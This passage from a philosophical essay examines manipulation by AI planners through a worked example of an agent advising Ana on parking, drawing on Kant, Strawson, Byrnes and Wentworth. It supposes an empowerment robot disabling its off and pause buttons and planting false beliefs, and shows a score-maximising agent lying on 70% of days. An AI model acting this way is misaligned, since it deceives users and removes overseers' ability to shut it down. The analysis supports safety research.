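- It sometimes asks for confirmation before obeying. In one simple model, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks twice.
- It offers a limited number of options, because people choose badly from long menus.

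The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose ζ is 2 and β is about 2, which means the person picks the option they want 88% of the time when there are two. X is then 1.55 with two options and 2.13 with six, but it falls to 1.57 with twenty because the person gets what they want only 28% of the time.

This objective removes one reason to change people's preferences. The robot can't score better by making Bob want something easier to provide, because it scores itself on the same list of possible goals whatever he wants. But it may still change what he wants as a side effect, and it has other reasons to influence him. Its estimate of his power depends on how well he reasons and what he expects of other people. It could raise that estimate by teaching him useful skills or by deceiving him. Heitzig and Potham say the robot might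 give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to cooperate less well. They suggest a penalty for the gap between what people expect others to do and what those others will do.

They also worry that a robot that does research and shares the results may gain more power than the people it helps, if it alone can understand some of those results. People may lose the robot's help if they can switch it off permanently, so it will usually disable a button that destroys it and keep one that pauses it. If it thinks it is very helpful, it may disable the pause button too. An inaccurate model of people could also make it overestimate their power.

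Designers still have to judge what matters when they write the list of goals. If the list divides meals into a thousand kinds and careers into two, the robot will gain far more by opening restaurants than by opening up professions to people. Giving more weight to the goals people are likely to care about would fix this, but the designers would then need to know what people care about, and the robot's help could change that too.

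## What respect for a person's agency requires

Heitzig and Potham's robot tries to widen people's options without judging what they should want, but it might give them false beliefs if that raised its estimate of their power. Many people would object to this even if the estimate was correct, because they object to how the robot treats people, whatever options those people end up with. Philosophers explain the objection in different ways, and some think a planner can wrong people just by forecasting what they will do.

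### Kant and Strawson

Immanuel Kant argued in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat people merely as means, but always at the same time as ends. The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary exchanges. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home and the driver uses the passenger to earn a living, but each knows what the other is doing and can agree to it. Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. He treats the lender merely as a means, because the lender can't agree to a plan that works only if he doesn't know about it.

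Ana's agent uses her as a means whenever it earns 10 from her train journey, just as the taxi driver uses the passenger. Whether it uses her merely as a means depends on what else affects how it treats her.

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) contrasts two attitudes we can take towards another person. When we take the participant attitude, we deal with someone as a fellow member of a relationship, and we care about their intentions towards us as well as the results. If someone treads on my hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if he did it while trying to help me, but I will resent it much more. When we take the objective attitude, we see the person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We may still feel pity or fear, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson adds that we can talk to such a person and even negotiate with him, but only pretend to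 reason with him.

People take the objective attitude to very young children. They sometimes take it to ordinary adults too, for relief from the strains of a relationship, to help in making policy, or out of curiosity. Strawson thought human beings can't normally keep this up for long. A computer program that plans around people has no such difficulty, so this limit would not protect people from the program.

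Strawson didn't think that determinism would force us to take the objective attitude to everyone. We excuse someone who didn't know what he was doing, and we don't expect adult conduct from a child, but determinism wouldn't imply that everyone is ignorant or childish. Allais, in *Freedom and Forgiveness*, compares this with Kant's view that we can consider the same action in two ways, as an event with natural causes and as something a responsible person did.

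The objective attitude, as Strawson describes it, combines regarding people as natural objects who don't deserve blame with managing them instead of reasoning with them, but the two may be separable. Sommers, in *The Objective Attitude*, accepts this view of people but says Strawson gives little or no argument that it leads to managing them. The philosopher Susan Wolf had feared that people who always took the objective attitude would choose friends the way they choose clothes or furniture. Sommers replies that a person is still human when we see her as part of nature, so we would still choose friends as human friends. If he is right, a planner could regard Ana's decision as entirely the result of earlier causes and still offer her reasons.

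### Whether a forecast is an insult

Véliz (2026) argues in *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* that it is arrogant to predict people's futures as if they were the weather. Doing so treats people as "inert objects", although they have a say in what happens and can defy the odds. In an earlier essay, which Pennington (2022) quotes, she says that respecting someone includes acknowledging their ability to change themselves and their circumstances. If we decide we know a person's future and treat them accordingly, we deny them the chance to prove us wrong.

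Véliz's examples are mostly of institutions that act on forecasts, such as lenders, insurers, employers and courts. If most employers use similar programs and the programs rate a woman as unemployable, she won't get a job, and nobody will find out whether she would have been good at it. She can't easily contest the decision either, because it rests on patterns in data rather than stated criteria. Véliz also thinks that predictions often work as instructions, and in an interview with Lawfare she calls many of them "veiled commands".

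Yet friends predict one another all the time. In *Against Strawsonian Epistemology*, Kornblith defends this against philosophers who have extended Strawson's ideas to trust. One of them, Berislav Marušić, thinks that if you believe what someone says because you have evidence that they are reliable, you aren't trusting them. When Kornblith's wife tells him that she will be late for dinner, he believes her without reviewing her record, but decades of evidence that she is honest still support his belief. He also discounts what his friend Jerry says about Jerry's own children, because Jerry never sees their faults, and this doesn't harm the friendship. Using such evidence doesn't mean regarding people as objects, because part of the evidence is that they have thoughts and feelings.

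Promises are a harder case. Suppose Mary has tried and failed several times to give up smoking, and now promises Ibrahim that she will quit. If he answers that people with her record usually fail, she may reasonably feel insulted, even if he is right, because he has responded to her promise with a statistic. He could believe the same forecast and still accept her promise and help her keep it.

The same is true of acting on forecasts. Ana's agent doesn't reserve a seat on days when she has luggage, because she usually drives. She takes the train on 10% of those days, or 4% of all days, and has no reservation. If she can ask for a seat, the agent has only used the forecast to set a default, which she can easily override. If the railway refused to sell tickets to people with luggage because they usually drive, she would be in the position that Véliz describes. The forecast is the same in both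 cases, but only the railway would take the decision away from her. Hieronymi's distinction between certainty and imperviousness implies that even a certain forecast would not show that the choice no longer depended on Ana.

### Five accounts of manipulation

A forecast can also tell a planner what to say to get the choice it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) imagines Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He might exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People call all of these manipulation, but it is difficult to find a definition that covers them all. (Such tactics are much more limited than the total control that critics of Molina had in mind.)

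One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. A subliminal advert would do this if it could make people buy a drink without thinking. But this definition leaves out everything Irving does, since Tonya still thinks about what to do. Widening it to cover every non-rational influence would include too much, such as dressing well for a job interview or showing smokers graphic pictures of diseased lungs.

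Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers deception and many ways of exploiting psychological biases, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are easy to notice. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's real intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone isn't hiding their intention either.

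On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, counts false beliefs, inappropriate emotions and excessive attention to something unimportant as faulty. In *Othello*, Iago gives Othello all three. Philosophers disagree about whether the state of mind must really be faulty or whether the manipulator need only think it is. Much peer pressure and emotional blackmail seems to involve no trickery.

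Those tactics fit better with the idea that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. For instance, a doctor might make clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient might take it to keep him happy. Most philosophers who describe manipulation this way think pressure is only one form of it. Some combine the accounts and say manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common.

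Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The manipulator may use good reasons or bad ones, but chooses them because they work, and doesn't care whether the other person has good reason to act. Under Massimo Renzo's stricter definition, the manipulator must intend to make people respond badly to their reasons, which includes getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both accounts need to specify which reasons count, since what is good for someone may differ from what she believes is good for her, or from what is morally right.

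### Four messages to Ana

Suppose Ana gets the message "The car park may be full" in four different situations:

- **Routine.** The agent passes on whatever the car park's sensors show, and today they show that it is nearly full.
- **False.** The sensors show plenty of spaces.
- **Picked for effect.** The car park is nearly full, but the agent sends the message only because, of all the true things it could say, this is the most likely to get Ana onto the train.
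- **For her sake.** The car park is nearly full, and the agent tells Ana because she would want to know.

In each case, the message's cost and its effect on Ana are unchanged, so sending it and reserving a seat is still worth 8. But the accounts of manipulation give different answers.

| Is it manipulation? | Routine | False | Picked for effect | For her sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
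| Hidden influence | No | Yes | If the agent hides its purpose | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | If it leaves Ana with a false picture | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Failing to track reasons | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Taken literally, "bypassing reason" doesn't even describe the lie, because Ana thinks about the false message and draws a sensible conclusion from it. None of the messages pressures her, though sending one every five minutes would.

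The accounts differ most on the message the agent picked for its effect. If the agent also knows about an empty car park across the road and doesn't mention it, Ana may wrongly conclude that she can't park, in which case the agent has tricked her with a true statement. But if there is nowhere else to park, Ana has an accurate belief and a good reason to take the train, so on a trickery account nothing has gone wrong. On Gorin's account, the agent has still manipulated her, because it would have said something else if that had worked better.

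It may seem odd to object to a message that was true and useful. The objection makes more sense if we consider what the agent would do on other days. Suppose the car park is nearly full on 30% of days, whether or not Ana has luggage. An agent that sends the warning only on those days earns 8 on them. On the others it reserves a seat only if she has no luggage, which earns 5.76 on average, because leaving the seat free also pays when she drives. Its overall average is

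0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5.76 = 6.43

An agent that sends the warning every day scores 8, as long as Ana keeps believing it. The score depends on the probability that she takes the train after a warning, but not on the probability that the car park is full. A planner that maximises this score will therefore lie to her on 70% of days, without any particular wish to deceive her. On the other 30%, the warning is true only because the car park happens to be full.

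Forbidding false statements would stop the lies, but the agent would still have no reason to tell Ana when there was plenty of space. An agent that acted for her sake would tell her, even though she would then be more likely to drive. So the calculation lacks a connection between what the agent says and what Ana has reason to do. We can look for that connection by changing the facts and checking whether the message changes with them.

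An agent can care about Ana's welfare and still fail to respect her agency. Suppose it knows that the brakes on her car are worn, and it lies about the car park because it expects her to ignore a warning about the brakes. The lie may save her life, but it tricks her into doing the right thing for the wrong reason, which Renzo counts as manipulation. Some philosophers think manipulation can sometimes be justified, and this might be such a case. But if the agent lies in cases like this, Ana has to accept that any of its messages might be false whenever it thinks she is better off deceived.

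Truthful agents also have to choose their words. If there is a 60% chance that the car park is full, the agent can mention that or the 40% chance of a space, and Ana may respond differently to each. Surgeons face the same problem, because some evidence suggests that more patients choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. Choosing the wording on purpose can still be manipulative, though some people disagree because every wording has some effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but a man still isn't entitled to shove a rival out of the door so that the rival misses a job interview.

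### Byrnes's argument

All this assumes that a planner could recognise manipulation and have some reason to avoid it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled loosely on the human brain, doubts this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ordinarily think that a free choice starts with the person who makes it. They imagine a self whose wants have no earlier cause.
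2. Ordinary ideas of agency and manipulation depend on this picture. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back past Ahmed to Bob's free will, and say that Bob manipulated him.
3. No such uncaused self exists. People's decisions, and even their deepest desires, result from their biology and their surroundings, which include what others say to them.
4. A sufficiently capable AI will have accurate beliefs about people, and its goals will depend on concepts that fit those beliefs.
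5. A goal of not manipulating people will therefore not restrain it, because the concept has no clear place in its model of the world.

Byrnes supports the first premise with an account of how we come to see other creatures as having wills. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict exactly how his hand will move, but can predict that he will end up drinking. We describe this by saying that he wants coffee, and we treat the unpredictability as part of the man, though it comes from the observer's ignorance. If someone then explains that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want food, he may seem a little like a puppet. Byrnes thinks that as a model of a person improves, it makes less sense to say that the person is expressing their agency.

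Byrnes considers the objection that people manage well enough with the same mistaken picture. The moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, and people who see this illusion can still work at NASA. But engineers who plan a flight to the moon use physics and ignore the illusion. Similarly, he expects an AI that is good at predicting people to plan with its accurate model and ignore the picture that contains the idea of manipulation. He adds that people who become skilled at changing others' desires usually make full use of the skill and call it inspiration or leadership.

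He also doesn't think it would be safe to have an AI learn from people's judgements of which conversations are good and bad, because those judgements can change, and an AI with some other aim might gradually shift them in its favour. One commenter replied that people could instruct an AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulation and to tell them about doubtful cases. Another answered that an AI with the goal of filling the world with pink ponies would look for forms of persuasion that people didn't recognise as manipulation.

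### Reasons without an uncaused chooser

Compatibilists can reject the second premise. The five accounts of manipulation refer to false beliefs, hidden influences, pressure and reasons, all of which can exist in a world where everything has a cause. None of the accounts mentions an uncaused self. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes deception as one agent telling another something false, which the second believes and acts on in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. Byrnes agrees that one can describe particular cases without mentioning free will, but he thinks the idea still influences how people understand them.

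Many compatibilists say that a person is free if she can recognise reasons and respond to them. Sommers notes that even philosophers who deny that anyone deserves blame accept that people have such abilities. Suppose a planner has a perfect model of Ana, and everything she does has a cause. The model might show this:

| | Car park full | Car park has spaces |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports what the sensors show | She takes the train | She drives |
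| The agent always warns her | She takes the train | She takes the train |

In the first row, Ana's journey depends on whether she can park, but in the second the agent has cut that connection. A planner needs a good model of Ana to detect this difference, and a better model would make it clearer. So an accurate model can still include the idea of manipulation even if it contains no uncaused chooser.

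This reply works less well when the agent changes what someone fundamentally wants. Byrnes imagines an AI that brainwashes him into wanting to make as many paperclips as possible. He could then respond intelligently to every reason that bears on making paperclips. A compatibilist can answer that the new desire didn't arise from his responding to reasons. But using that answer in general would require knowing which basic desires people have reason to adopt, and people disagree about this, as they do about Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise. It is much easier to tell whether Ana's belief about the car park is true.

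The reply also doesn't show that a planner would give the difference any weight. An agent that scores only train journeys could use the table to conclude that it should always warn Ana. Byrnes's conclusion may therefore be right about some agents even if his second premise is false. To restrain the agent, its designers have to include the distinction in its objective.

### Wentworth's argument from subgoals

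John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, commented that a capable AI may need some form of restraint just to work properly. A general way to solve a hard problem is to divide it into smaller ones and give each to a part of the system. A part might be able to achieve its own subgoal more easily by taking over another part and making it work on that subgoal too, but if parts did this all the time, the system couldn't solve complicated problems. A capable system must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth suspects there is one natural way to do it. If so, "manipulation" would have a precise meaning that AI systems could discover for themselves.

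Byrnes replied with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. A very hot dryer would work but shrink it. Nobody would give up looking nice just to get the sweater dry, because they keep that goal at the back of their mind while they think about drying. On his view, the person is pursuing one overall goal and attending to different pieces of it, so the brain doesn't need a rule to stop separate parts from manipulating each other.

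Wentworth answered that the part concerned with drying would more likely draw attention away from the goal of looking nice than delete it, and that people do often get caught up in a subgoal and forget why they wanted it. Byrnes agreed, but said people later notice they have missed their real goal and learn from the mistake.

Wentworth admits that he hasn't shown what the natural restraint would be. His argument also doesn't carry over directly from the parts of a system to the people it deals with. Training will tend to remove interference between parts because it makes the whole system fail. But if Ana's agent misleads her, its score goes up. So even if AI systems had a precise concept of manipulation for their own parts, they would need a further reason to apply it to people.

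### Having no stake in what someone concludes

One way to avoid manipulation would be to build an agent that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they decide. The information might change their minds, but the agent wouldn't have chosen it to push them in a particular direction. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary ideas of manipulation well.

The path-specific agent has no stake in Ana's journey, so it never sends the message, even when the car park is full. It doesn't manipulate her, but it doesn't help her either. A useful agent would need some reason to tell her about the car park.

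Byrnes's own objection is that a good explainer can't be indifferent to the result. He wants AI systems to discover important and surprising things and explain them to people. To do this well, an AI has to notice where its listeners are confused and look for clearer explanations. It is then planning to change what they believe and, since beliefs affect desires, to change to some extent what they want.

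A commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming for them to accept the conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it because of a bias, the AI would not try to get around the bias. Teachers often work this way. A teacher can mark a student down for misdescribing an argument and give full marks to one who describes it correctly but rejects it.

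Designers could reward the agent for making Ana's beliefs about parking more accurate. Suppose she thinks she has a 70% chance of finding a space, but the real chance is 20%. The agent's penalty would be the squared difference between her estimated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if she finds a space and 0 if she doesn't.

| What the agent does | Ana's probability of a space | Expected penalty |
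|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 70% | 0.41 |
| Tells her the real chance | 20% | 0.16 |
| Convinces her that it is full | 0% | 0.20 |

The agent does best by telling Ana the truth, even though exaggerating would put her on the train more often. The designers would have to prevent the agent from lowering the penalty by filling the car park itself, which would make her belief easier to get right. They would also have to choose which beliefs to score. If they scored her beliefs about parking but not about train delays, she might choose the train because of an accurate but one-sided picture.

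Another commenter proposed a way to tell whether an agent has a stake in the result. If an AI is manipulating people into wanting pink ponies, we can predict what they will want without knowing anything about who they are. If it is giving them honest advice, the result should depend on who they are. Without the message, Ana is much less likely to take the train when she has luggage, but after the message the chance is 90% whether or not she has luggage, so the result no longer depends on her circumstances. This is a reason to suspect manipulation but not proof of it, because a car park that really is full gives everyone the same reason to take the train.

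Byrnes's expert may also be wrong. Another commenter pointed out that someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory may work just as hard to make others understand it, and can't tell by introspection that he differs from the expert. An agent that aims only for people to understand the evidence does less damage when it is mistaken, because it leaves them free to reject its conclusion.

Explaining can still change people's basic values. Max Harms, whose work Byrnes discusses, would let an AI tell him that a shop is closed, which changes only his plans. He wouldn't want it to tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much he cares about pigs. Another commenter would require an AI to be honest when it changes people's predictions and to get their explicit consent before it changes their preferences. Byrnes thinks the distinction between plans and basic values is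 too complex for him to build into the kind of AI he studies. It is also hard to apply, because someone who learns a plain fact about how farmers keep pigs may come to care more about pigs.

One commenter suggested that AI systems should mainly influence people's beliefs about questions they have asked. This would at least let people choose the subject. Ana can ask about parking, for example, or ask the agent to tell her about anything likely to make her late, whichever way she travels. The broader request would cover a closed bridge she has never heard of and so can't ask about.
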